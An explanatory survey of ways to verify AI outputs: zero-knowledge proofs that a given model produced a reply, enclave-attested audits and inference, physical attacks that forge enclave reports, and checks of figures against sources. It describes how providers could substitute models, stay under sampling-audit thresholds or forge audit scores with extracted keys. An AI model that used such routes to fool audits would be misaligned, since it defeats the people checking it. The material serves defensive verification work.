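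The last step is to hide the weights. Every Sable proof reveals a few entries of the stretched list, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all the weights. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights with random masking, but each commitment can serve only 688,127 batches of requests. At 24 requests per batch, the provider has to make a new commitment after about 16.5 million requests.

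### FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick

FlashProve belongs to a class of proofs called zkSNARKs (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge). According to Lean's *ArkLib*, such proofs are usually far smaller than the computation behind them, and checking them usually takes much less work than re-running it.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main measurements. On one H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB, roughly a ten-thousandth of the size of the model's weights at four bits each. Checking the proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, without a GPU. Each commitment to the weights takes 39 minutes.

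Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes nine seconds for the same number. Part of the speedup comes from Maverick's design as a mixture of experts, a model that contains many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. FlashProve has to prove only the calculations the model did, which involve about 16 billion of its 400 billion weights. It also keeps the weights in about 290 GB of the computer's ordinary memory and sends them to the chip one layer at a time.

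FlashProve's headline speed depends on proving many requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 111 tokens per second for batches of 24 requests but only 17 for a single request. Batches of 64 reach 123, but the developers consider batches of that size unreliable on an 80 GB chip.

Proving a reply still takes far more GPU time than generating it. Anthropic compared FlashProve with the inference engine vLLM running Maverick on eight H100s. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time overall, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. A provider who wanted to prove every reply would need another 70 to 95 chips for every chip that serves customers.

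### What one proof covers

The 1,024 tokens, about 770 English words, include the prompt. The note on the Philippine economy and its short table of growth rates would fit, but a report that draws on several long documents would not.

The speed of 110 tokens per second includes prompt tokens. By default, Solberg explains, a FlashProve proof checks a single output token. It shows which token the model ranks first after a given text. A batch of 24 requests takes about 223 seconds, so one chip confirms an output token roughly every nine seconds. Proving a 300-token reply this way would require 300 proofs, which would occupy the chip for about 46 minutes and total 5.6 GB.

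FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply in one proof, using a looser standard than requiring each token to be the model's first choice. This makes it far more practical for a whole report, but a dishonest provider could use a cheaper model to write words that the committed model would have ranked a little lower.

FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, so the default proof applies only if the software always picks the top token. It also doesn't show that the reply is complete. Solberg points out that a reply with its end cut off passes as a shorter reply. If the Philippine note had ended with a warning that the pandemic year distorts the average, someone could remove the warning and the rest would still pass.

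A proof, like re-running, doesn't show that an agent's tools returned the results the model read. Solberg would accept text that the server inserts, such as retrieved documents, only if the client can check where it came from, for instance with a signed receipt.

### An integer version of the model

A finite field does not allow the kind of rounding that makes ordinary inference vary from run to run, so FlashProve and Sable both replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixes every rounding step in advance.

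The whole-number version sometimes chooses different words. On two sets of text from Wikipedia, FlashProve's first choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 13.7 percent. Many of these differences may be harmless cases in which the top choices were nearly tied. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

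The differences matter much more when a provider tries to prove a reply that an ordinary server produced. If the default FlashProve proof checks one token, roughly 7 to 9 percent of honest replies would fail. A provider can avoid this by serving the whole-number version to customers, but that means giving up the software it normally uses.

Liang Song, an independent researcher, objects to this approach in *FlashProve-Next*, which has no connection with Anthropic despite its name. Customers want to know whether the provider ran the advertised model, and a proof about a substitute doesn't establish that. Song also notes that whether an honest provider can produce a proof depends on hidden numbers inside the model, so each failure reveals a little about them. After enough failures, an observer can learn something that zero knowledge should have concealed.

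The first objection is weaker if the provider serves the whole-number version, because the proof then concerns the model that customers use. The provider would have to publish test results for that version, since results for the original would not fully apply.

### What the Lean proofs cover

Claude wrote part of FlashProve, and its choices can be hard for people to audit. According to Constantin, this is why the team stated the three main security guarantees (completeness, soundness and zero knowledge) in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

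All three apply to the protocol, the abstract description of what the prover and verifier do, and not to the software. Pogorelec describes a prover, a fast verifier in C++ and a slow verifier in Lean. The team proved that the Lean verifier accepts only claims that the soundness theorem covers. It tested the C++ verifier against the Lean one, and they agreed on every test proof. But an attacker would look for a proof on which they disagree, and tests can't rule one out. For an important reply, a careful client could run the Lean verifier as well.

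No Lean proof covers the prover, but this matters less to the client than to the provider. A sound verifier will reject false proofs even if a dishonest provider writes its own prover. For the provider, a faulty prover might fail on honest replies or reveal weights that the protocol should hide.

FlashProve therefore exists in three versions (the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code), and Anthropic doesn't promise that they match. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a person has to check that the definitions describe the right thing. If the formal description of the model left out a layer, the theorem could still be correct, but it would be about a different model. The team published an interactive viewer to help people compare the versions.

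In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Rahul Dalal, who also worked on FlashProve, describes a similar exercise. He had Claude write Lean proofs for VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to existing proof systems. The VEIL paper had thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments that no outside expert had reviewed. He considered the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from the paper's assumptions, but not a replacement for a thorough review.

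Faulty code can undermine a zero-knowledge proof, as a case from April 2026 shows. Google had published a proof that it possessed a very efficient quantum circuit for breaking a common type of encryption, which let it support the claim without publishing the circuit. Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof for a circuit that was better on every measure, even though it had no such circuit. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (Trail of Bits, 2026) explains that the company exploited memory and logic errors in the Rust code behind Google's proof. Until Google fixed the code, a valid proof was no evidence that anyone had the circuit, though Google's scientific claims still stand.

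### Other proof systems

Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, had the same worry as Anthropic, that a provider might secretly use a smaller model to save money. They tested their system on GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million weights. An earlier system, zkLLM from 2024, handled models of up to 13 billion weights. Solberg collected these figures for the four systems:

| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time | Hides weights |
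|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 2,048 | One A100 GPU | 803 s | Yes |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million weights | Not stated | 16-core processor | 21.8 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights | 24 requests of 1,024 | One H100 GPU | 223 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion weights | 4,096 | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s | No |

The times can't be compared directly because the proofs differ in size, so Solberg divides each time by the number of tokens and the number of weights used per token. This gives 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for zkLLM, 0.56 for FlashProve and 0.69 for Sable. Some of the improvement over zkLLM is due to newer chips. zkGPT can't be included because its developers don't say how many tokens they proved.

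The systems also prove different things. One Sable proof covers a whole reply, including every token, the decision to stop, and any random choices, which follow from a seed that the provider can't pick. This guarantee is more useful than FlashProve's for verifying a complete report from an open model. Sable handles up to 16,384 tokens, though longer texts take disproportionately more computation because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. A proof for 4,096 tokens is large, at 135 MiB, and costs 6.4 cents at the rental price Solberg uses.

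Sable's commitment is also simpler. It is a hash that anyone with a public model's weights can recompute to confirm which model it identifies. FlashProve's commitment can't be checked this way, because it is designed to keep the weights secret.

### Checking a sample

Few customers need a proof for every reply. FlashProve can make proofs after the provider has sent the replies, so an auditor could demand proofs for only a random sample. Proving one reply in a thousand would add 7 to 9.5 percent to the provider's GPU time. The provider would have to serve the whole-number model, because even honest replies would otherwise fail verification.

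Another way to save work is to check a small part of the computation behind each reply. Song's system lets the provider serve its model as usual and record the numbers that pass between steps. Afterwards, a program proves that randomly chosen steps are correct within the limits of normal rounding. Every check starts from the recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't build up from one step to the next. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, k random checks find a wrong step with probability

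1 – (1 – σ)^k.

Song's standard setting is designed to catch a provider when at least half of the computation is wrong, and uses 105 checks for each of three groups of steps. A provider running a different model would get almost every step wrong and fail the checks. But a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply without reaching that limit. Lowering the limit to a tenth takes 691 checks per group and makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work. Song has produced full proofs of this kind mainly for small models. One for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time.

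*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) goes further and drops the full proof. The provider puts all the intermediate values of a computation, called the execution trace, into a Merkle tree and commits to the root. The verifier then follows a random path through the trace. At each point, the provider opens the relevant entries and the verifier checks that they are consistent. In tests on an image classifier and on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, this cut the proving time from minutes to milliseconds.

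The price is a much weaker guarantee for any single reply. Suppose one audit catches a cheating provider with a probability of 5 percent. A hundred independent audits would catch it with a probability of

1 – 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994,

or 99.4 percent, provided that it cheats every time. If it cheats on only one reply in ten, the figure falls to 39 percent. A fine can make up for a low detection rate. At 5 percent, cheating stops paying once the fine is more than twenty times what the provider saves on a reply.

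Random paths are also bad at finding isolated changes. Substituting a model changes numbers throughout the trace, so many paths will reveal it, but a single altered number among billions will probably go undetected. Sum-check would catch it almost every time. The opened entries are also actual values from inside the model, so without further protection, a provider with secret weights reveals a little about the model in each audit.

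### When the right model gives a wrong answer

A critic might say that this effort goes into the wrong question. Readers of the Philippine note want to know how fast the economy grew, but the provider can supply a valid proof that model M wrote a wrong growth rate. Readers might even trust the figure more because they see the word "proof" next to it.

The criticism is correct about the figure, since FlashProve does not compare a reply with a source or with the world. The case for such proofs is that many other checks are worthless unless people know which model they are dealing with. If an independent evaluator finds that M copies 97 out of 100 growth rates correctly, that result is useful to a customer only if M is the model that answers. Participants in a workshop on AI verification paid particular attention to this use. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that proving which version of a model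 is running appears feasible with current methods. Such a proof would let auditors and users see whether the model in service is the one that outsiders tested or a modified version to which the results no longer apply.

Someone who pays for a large model through a reseller wants to receive that model, even if it is sometimes wrong. Anthropic also suggests that companies could use the proofs to detect whether an intruder has tampered with their servers, and that regulators could use them to check whether a provider's chips are serving only approved models.

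Even then, a test result is only an average. If a model is right 97 percent of the time, a proof that it produced a given reply doesn't show whether that reply is among the 3 percent that are wrong. Its accuracy may also differ on questions unlike those in the test. Researchers have also built proofs of a committed model's accuracy on a set of test questions, and these have the same problem.

The reply also depends on evidence that the name "M" refers to the weights behind a particular commitment. A FlashProve proof refers to those weights, but a reader can't verify the name from the commitment. An evaluator can provide this evidence by requesting proofs during the tests and publishing the commitment with the results. Customers can then check that their own proofs refer to the same commitment. When the provider replaces the commitment after 16.5 million requests, customers will need new evidence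 that the weights haven't changed.

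## Hardware attestation of AI evaluations

If an outside evaluator gives its test questions to the owner of a secret model, the owner could train the next model on them, and a good score would then mean little. The owner, in turn, risks theft of the model's weights by handing them over. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a computer where the two can run the test without showing each other the questions or the weights. The hardware also signs a report of which software it loaded.

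### How to check an enclave's report

According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the processor is meant to encrypt an enclave's memory with keys that the machine's operating system never gets, and to detect tampering with that memory. When the enclave starts, the processor also computes a hash, called a measurement, of the software loaded into it. Early enclaves could hold only a small program, but Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the current versions for servers, protect a whole virtual machine.

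Suppose an evaluator is about to send secret questions to an enclave on a machine it has never seen. The check goes roughly like this:

1. The evaluator sends a random number. The enclave creates a pair of encryption keys and gets a signed report containing the measurement, the public key and the random number, which shows that the report is new.
2. The evaluator checks the signature, then follows a chain of certificates from the key that made it to the chip maker's main key. It has to trust the chip maker to have designed the chip well, kept its keys secret and never certified a fake.
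3. The evaluator checks the version of the firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine, and rejects versions with known flaws. It has to trust the firmware's authors about flaws nobody has found yet.
4. The evaluator compares the measurement with the hash of the program it expects. To know what that program does, it has to read the source code and build the program itself, or trust the author.
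5. The evaluator encrypts the questions with the public key from the report, so that only the enclave can read them.

If the model runs on an Nvidia GPU, the evaluator needs a second report from the GPU and has to trust Nvidia as well.

None of these steps shows where the machine is or who can open its case. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives the example of Google, which publishes the firmware for its Intel enclaves. Anyone can run that firmware on a suitable machine at home and get a report that looks just like one from a Google data centre. The evaluator therefore has to trust the cloud operator to keep intruders and dishonest staff away from the hardware.

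### Attestable Audits: a benchmark with two secrets

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of such a test, built at the University of Cambridge. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the benchmark's code and questions. The auditor and the model's owner each check the enclave's report, then encrypt and upload their files. The enclave runs the benchmark and releases a single overall result, which reveals very little about the weights or the questions. It also publishes a signed record in a transparency log, linking the result to the hashes of the model, code and questions.

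An optional stage before the audit shrinks models that are too large for the enclave. An enclave converts the model to a version with less precise weights and signs a record containing the hashes of both versions. After the audit, the owner can load the model into another enclave to serve customers. That enclave stops if the model's hash differs from the one in the log.

The prototype used Nitro Enclaves, a service from Amazon's cloud business AWS, which had no GPUs. The team ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (conversations that may provoke a toxic reply). They compared the enclave with ordinary processors and with a 16-bit version of the model on a GPU:

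| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | XSum similarity score | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 0.47 | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 0.50 | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 0.49 | 1.7% |
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 0.58 | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by 10 percent. It roughly doubled the cost because the team had to rent a larger machine to leave some cores for the host system. Most of the remaining overhead came from running without a GPU. At 1.84 tokens per second, a 300-token reply takes nearly three minutes.

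At the prices Schnabl and colleagues give, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The ratio they report, 21.7, is for four cores without an enclave. They expect a finished version with GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

### What the signed score establishes

The record shows that this code gave this score for the model and questions with these hashes, provided the enclave worked as intended. It doesn't show that the questions are good. If the answer key gave Philippine growth in 2024 as 5.6 percent, the benchmark would mark the revised figure of 5.7 wrong, and the signature would still be valid. Outsiders can't check for such mistakes because they see only a hash of the questions, so they have to rely on the auditor and the regulator. Whether the score would hold on new questions is a separate statistical problem.

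The score can also depend on luck. The same 4-bit model got between 48.6 and 52.6 percent on MMLU in the three set-ups without a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small differences to random sampling. An owner who could repeat the test in private could publish the best result. The protocol makes this difficult because the auditor must upload the questions to each new enclave and can therefore count the runs.

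The record from the optional first stage shows only that the smaller model was derived from the full one. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that an owner could serve the full model and use this record to convince others that the audit of the smaller one is a valid approximation, but the record doesn't show how closely the two models' results match. In their test, the 4-bit model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit one, partly because it also had a shorter context.

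Schnabl and colleagues, who use Amazon's Nitro enclaves, write that full memory encryption keeps out attackers with physical access. But according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Nitro has no memory encryption and does not protect against an Amazon insider who can reach the machine. Amazon also signs the reports, so the auditor and the owner depend on one company for nearly everything.

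Auditors could repeat an audit on hardware from several vendors and let readers choose which report to believe. This would make a false score harder to pass off, but it would put the audit's secrets at greater risk, because breaking any one enclave would expose them.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test of this kind on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which ran in a GPU enclave on Google Cloud. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing organisation AVERI tested the model first, with unreleased prompts from the benchmark developer MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested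 it with its own unreleased prompts.

Google owned both the model and the data centre. The test used Confidential Space, a Google Cloud product in which a Google-run service normally checks the hardware's report and signs the result. The evaluators therefore still had to trust Google not to access their questions.

### Attested inference services

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. It began in 2024 on Apple's own chips, and in June 2026 Apple extended it to Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the programs that run on these servers, and Apple devices will trust only software that Apple has approved. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google Cloud hardware it uses. For components that could leak user data, attestation must rest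 on keys from at least two independent vendors, so a stolen key from one vendor should not be enough to forge an attestation that an iPhone would accept.

According to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Google's contribution includes an open-source version of the software that hosts Apple's virtual machines. In June, Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections over a summer preview. It promised security researchers access to live servers in a research mode, with details to follow later in the year.

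Google's Private AI Compute service gives outsiders less to inspect. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that the company publishes a hash of each server program before the program handles any requests. The hash doesn't help outsiders find out what a program does unless they have a copy of the program. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in future releases.

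Google paid the security firm NCC Group to review its Private AI Compute system. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) reports on 100 person-days of work, which did not cover the underlying AMD enclave platform. The auditors found that a user's phone encrypts its data for a key that Google holds. Google's internal systems, rather than the phone, check a server's attestation report before letting the server use that key. The auditors concluded that this protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still expose their data. They considered this risk unavoidable because Google designs the chips that run the model.

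Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced in September that the service would get memory that persists across a user's devices. The original design discarded user data after each session, so outsiders will now also need evidence about how Google protects the data it stores. In November TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported on Google's first AI chip for confidential computing, the TPU 8tx, which works alongside AMD processors.

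Nvidia supplies hardware to other companies' services and offers outsiders a signed report from each GPU. When Schnabl's team wrote their paper, Nvidia's enclaves could not span several GPUs, which limited model size. The newer Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the traffic between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Apple's expanded service uses these GPUs.

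Smaller companies are offering confidential inference too. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the Canadian company Cohere plans to publish all of its serving software so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or leak customers' data.

### Signing each reply

These services use attestation mainly for privacy. The user's device checks that it is talking to an approved server before sending anything, but someone who later receives a copy of the reply can't repeat that check unless the enclave signed the reply.

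In the last stage of Attestable Audits, the enclave returns a signed record with every reply, linking the reply to the prompt, the hash of the model and the audit score. The record also includes a measurement of the software that produced it, which an ordinary receipt signed by an operator does not. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a user could show the record to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something.

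Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, propose similar records for models that run on a personal computer or an office server. The record would contain the time, hashes of the question, the reply and the weights, the device's identity, the precision of the weights and the version of the inference software. A TPM, a small security chip found in many computers, would sign it. To check a reply, an auditor would:

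1. trace the chip's certificate to its manufacturer,
2. check the signature,
3. compare the system's measurements with approved values,
4. compare the hash of the weights with the one the model's developer published, and
5. hash the reply and compare the result with the record.

In this design, the TPM signs whatever record the computer's software submits, together with measurements of software that the computer loaded earlier. The TPM doesn't run the model itself, so an attacker who takes over the inference program after those measurements could submit a false record and get a valid signature. An enclave reduces this risk by isolating the program from the rest of the machine, though a bug in the program itself would still be dangerous.

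Enclaves can also sign the results of ordinary data analysis. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) proposes that researchers run their published code and data in an enclave and keep the report. For the Philippine note, such a report could show that a certain program computed an average of 3.0 percent from file F. Readers would not have to run the program again, but they would still have to decide whether the simple mean was the right average.

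### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks on enclaves. All of them used an interposer, a device that sits between a computer's memory modules and their slots:

| Attack | Cost of equipment | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under $50 | Secrecy and integrity of memory in Intel's SGX enclaves; attestation of AMD virtual machines |
| WireTap | About $1,000 | Secrecy of the keys behind SGX reports |
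| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of the keys behind Intel's SGX and TDX reports, and of keys inside AMD virtual machines |

The first two attacks worked on servers with an older type of memory, DDR4, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the threat to the current type, DDR5. Chuang, Seto and colleagues note that earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. The attacker also needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system.

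The attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted versions match, so someone watching the memory traffic can recognise repeated values and use them to work out a secret. Chuang and colleagues call this encryption a step back from Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers. Intel made the change to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

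With an Intel key extracted in this way, the team could sign reports for enclaves that did not exist, and the reports passed Intel's checks at the highest level of trust. The team could also present a genuine report from an Nvidia GPU in another computer as if it came from their own, while running their software with no protection.

For an AI evaluation, a forged report is worse than a leaked question, because a forger could attest any score for any model and a reader following the usual verification steps would accept it. A model's owner who runs the audit on its own machines has both the motive to forge a report and the physical access needed to do it. An owner who rents a machine from an independent cloud company normally can't reach the memory modules, which makes the attack much harder.

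Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to withstand such attacks. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic.

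Since then, most efforts have tried to show who has the machine. The Proof of Cloud project sends human witnesses to confirm that a cloud provider controls a particular processor, which is slow for thousands of machines. Intel has specified a way for operators to sign such a statement themselves, but had not released the tools when the Ritual essay appeared. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse their own machines. Some blockchain projects now admit only machines on an approved list. All of these measures require readers to trust an operator or a witness, although many people adopted enclaves to avoid trusting operators.

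Restricting physical access to the hardware doesn't stop every attack. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described how to use software alone to extract the attestation secret from EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor.

### Comparison with zero-knowledge proofs

Enclaves add far less computing time than zero-knowledge proofs. Schnabl's enclave slowed the model by 10 percent, while a FlashProve proof takes at least 72 times as much GPU time as generating the text. An enclave can also run the original model with random sampling, run the benchmark's code, and hide the evaluator's questions from the model's owner. A FlashProve proof doesn't hide the questions, because the provider has to process the prompt. But a proof's soundness depends only on mathematical assumptions, such as the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash, and on correct verification software, not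 on who built the chip or who has the machine. If that software has a bug, developers can fix it and check old proofs again, whereas rechecking the signature on an enclave's report won't reveal that someone forged it with a stolen chip key.

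## Checking figures and quotations against their sources

An enclave's report can show which program wrote the Philippine note, but someone still has to compare the note with file F. Software can do much of this work. Given the location in the source, a program can match a growth rate to an official table, or a quotation to an article, in a fraction of a second.

Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN), the World Bank proposal, does this for figures in a chatbot's answers. Solatorio designed it because a model may receive the right figure from a database and still write a different one, even when it cites the source. The World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* adds that average accuracy rates don't much help a journalist who needs to know whether a particular figure is right.

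### How a number gets its check mark

When the chatbot looks up Philippine growth, the database returns a record:

| Field | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | clm_7ef6 |
| Indicator | GDP growth |
| Entity | Philippines |
| Time | 2024 |
| Value | 5.7 |
| Unit | Percent |
| Metadata | Details such as the dataset version |

The model has instructions to put every figure it takes from the database inside a tag that contains the record's identifier. The program that displays the answer also has the record, which it gets from the database and not from the model. It looks up the record named in each tag and compares the two numbers under a policy, which lists the matching rules that the application allows. If v is the displayed number and v* the value in the record, the four possible rules are:

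- Exact: v = v*.
- Rounded to d decimal places: round_d(v) = round_d(v*).
- Alias: v × s = v*, where s is an approved multiplier, such as 1,000 for "thousand".
- Tolerance: |v – v*| ≤ max(δ, ρ|v*|), and the text includes an approved qualifier such as "about". Here δ is a fixed margin and ρ a proportion of the value.

If the source figure is 5.7, a tagged 5.7 passes the exact rule. A tagged 6 fails that rule but passes if the policy allows rounding to whole numbers. A tolerance of 10 percent allows a difference of up to 0.57, so "about 6" also passes.

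The rounding rule is loose because it rounds both the displayed figure and the source value. If the policy allows whole numbers, a displayed 6.4 passes whenever the source value rounds to 6. Requiring v = round_d(v*) would prevent this. The exact rule can be too strict. In Solatorio's sample conversation, the record contained 5.69201612823412, the model wrote 5.69, and the display showed a warning.

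A number that passes gets a check mark, and the reader can hover over it to see its source. A tagged number that fails gets a warning, and an untagged number gets no mark, even if it is correct. Engineers call this design fail-closed because the program withholds approval when it can't complete a check.

The display program adds the mark based on its comparison with the source, because a model can type "verified" whether or not the two match. A model could still type a check mark after an untagged number and mislead a hurried reader, so the program's mark must be something plain text can't imitate.

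By Solatorio's soundness theorem, any number the program marks as verified matches some record under the policy. The proof takes one line, because the program gives the mark only after finding a match. The theorem is close to a restatement of the design, and it applies to a real chatbot only if the programmers implemented the design correctly. The description accompanying Solatorio's published code calls PCN "formally verified", which refers to short proofs like this one and not to a machine check of the code.

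### A correct number in a wrong sentence

If the model writes that Vietnam's economy grew by 5.7 percent but tags the number with the Philippine record, the number still gets a check mark. A reader who hovers over it may see that the record is about the Philippines, but many readers won't look. In a milder case from Solatorio's sample, the model wrote that growth in 2024 "is projected to be 5.69%", although the year was over and the figure was an official estimate. If the policy had allowed rounding, the number would have passed even though "projected" was wrong.

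PCN also can't correct its source data. If a record was made from the January file, PCN would still show a check mark for 5.6 after the April revision.

How many numbers get a mark depends on how reliably the model adds tags. Solatorio reports that early experiments suggest "reasonable recall" but gives no measurements. The World Bank has since made PCN an optional feature of Data360 Chat, its chatbot for development statistics. The bank's *Data AI Chatbot* says an "unverified" label indicates that the model answered without data from a tool, but the label could equally indicate that the model copied the figure correctly and omitted the tag.

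Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, tested a related method on 150 credit card recommendations per model. A conventional program chose the cards, and a language model explained the choice and listed the numbers it had used. A checker then looked for each listed number in the program's output. It found 388 number errors from GPT-4o-mini, 182 from Llama-3.3-70B and none from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of these errors were only formatting differences, because the checker compared strings of characters and rejected 2400.0 when the record had 2400.00. The checker did not check numbers that the model used in its explanation but left off the list, whereas PCN would have shown them without a mark.

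Gupta's checker also accepts a number that occurs anywhere in the program's output for that customer, so the annual fee of one card can pass as the fee of another. *FinVeriQA* (2026) describes a similar weakness in its system for answering questions about companies. The system rejects any draft containing a number that is missing from its notes, but doesn't check that the number comes from a note about the right company.

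### How often the number belongs to something else

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found that most of the unsupported numbers in one set of AI-written research papers came from the agents' own files but were attached to the wrong thing. They examined 256 numbers from 18 papers by AI agents that had run their own experiments. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, and 158 came from the experiment the paper described. The other 53 had no proper support, but 47 of them appeared in the agent's files as values for something else. Some agents had reported a standard deviation as a mean, or a single run as an average of several. One paper gave 1.57 as a measure of overhead in a quantum computation, but the matching entry recorded that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

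A program that only searched the files for each value would have accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a stricter checker. It compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around each matching value in the files, and scores the overlap. It then repeats the search with ten decoys, such as 0.4581 and 0.4585 for 0.4583. It certifies the number only if the overlap is high enough and no decoy scores as high.

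The checker certified 85 numbers, and human annotators agreed on 78 of them. It left another 126 uncertified, though 80 of those were properly supported. A certificate is therefore good evidence that a number belongs where the paper puts it, but a missing certificate is mostly a reason for a person to check the number.

The matching is easier if the agent has to name its source as it writes. *Vibe-Trading* (2026) describes a system for financial research in which each declared number refers to a particular tool call or test run, and a matching value from another run doesn't count. The system also doesn't accept files that the model wrote or edited as evidence of a tool's output, because a model could otherwise save an invented number to a file and cite the file. The signed tool receipts described earlier would serve the same purpose.

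### Calculated figures

The 3.0 percent average in the Philippine note is not in file F, so PCN has no record to compare it with. Solatorio leaves calculated values to future work. *Vibe-Trading* handles them by checking each input to the calculation and then that the stated formula gives the stated result.

A more general solution is to attach a database query to the figure. In SQL, the standard language for such queries, the average could come with

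SELECT AVG(growth) FROM F WHERE year BETWEEN 2020 AND 2024

and anyone with the file can run this line and get 3.0. *From Question-First to Analyst-First* (2026) describes a business reporting system that attaches a query to every figure and runs it again before showing the report. If the query fails or returns a different number, the system hides that part of the report.

This catches invented and miscopied results, but not a query that calculates the wrong thing. If the model's query leaves out 2020, it returns 6.1, and a note that gives the average as 6.1 passes. The risk is greater when one model writes both the sentence and the query, since a single misunderstanding can affect both. *From Question-First to Analyst-First* likewise notes that a match doesn't show that the business definition behind a figure is right. Choosing a suitable statistical method is a separate problem.

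### Proving a query on private data

Readers can't run a query again if the data are secret. A hospital might want to publish the average recovery time of its patients, for example, without releasing their records. Gu, Fang and Nawab (2024), in *PoneglyphDB*, use zero-knowledge proofs for such cases:

1. The hospital publishes a commitment to its database. An auditor trusted by both sides reads the raw data and confirms that the commitment belongs to the real database.
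2. A client sends an SQL query.
3. The hospital runs the query and produces a proof that this query, run on the committed data, gives this answer.
4. The client checks the proof without seeing any patient's record.

The proof has to rule out a hospital that quietly drops inconvenient patients. To compute an average for each group of patients, the system sorts the records by group and proves that the sorted table contains the same records as the original, with none missing or added. A standard test for this uses a random number X. If one list contains a₁, a₂, … and the other b₁, b₂, …, the prover shows that

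(X – a₁)(X – a₂)… = (X – b₁)(X – b₂)…

The order of the factors does not matter, but a missing or altered record almost certainly makes the two products unequal. The system then keeps a running total for each group and divides it by the number of records.

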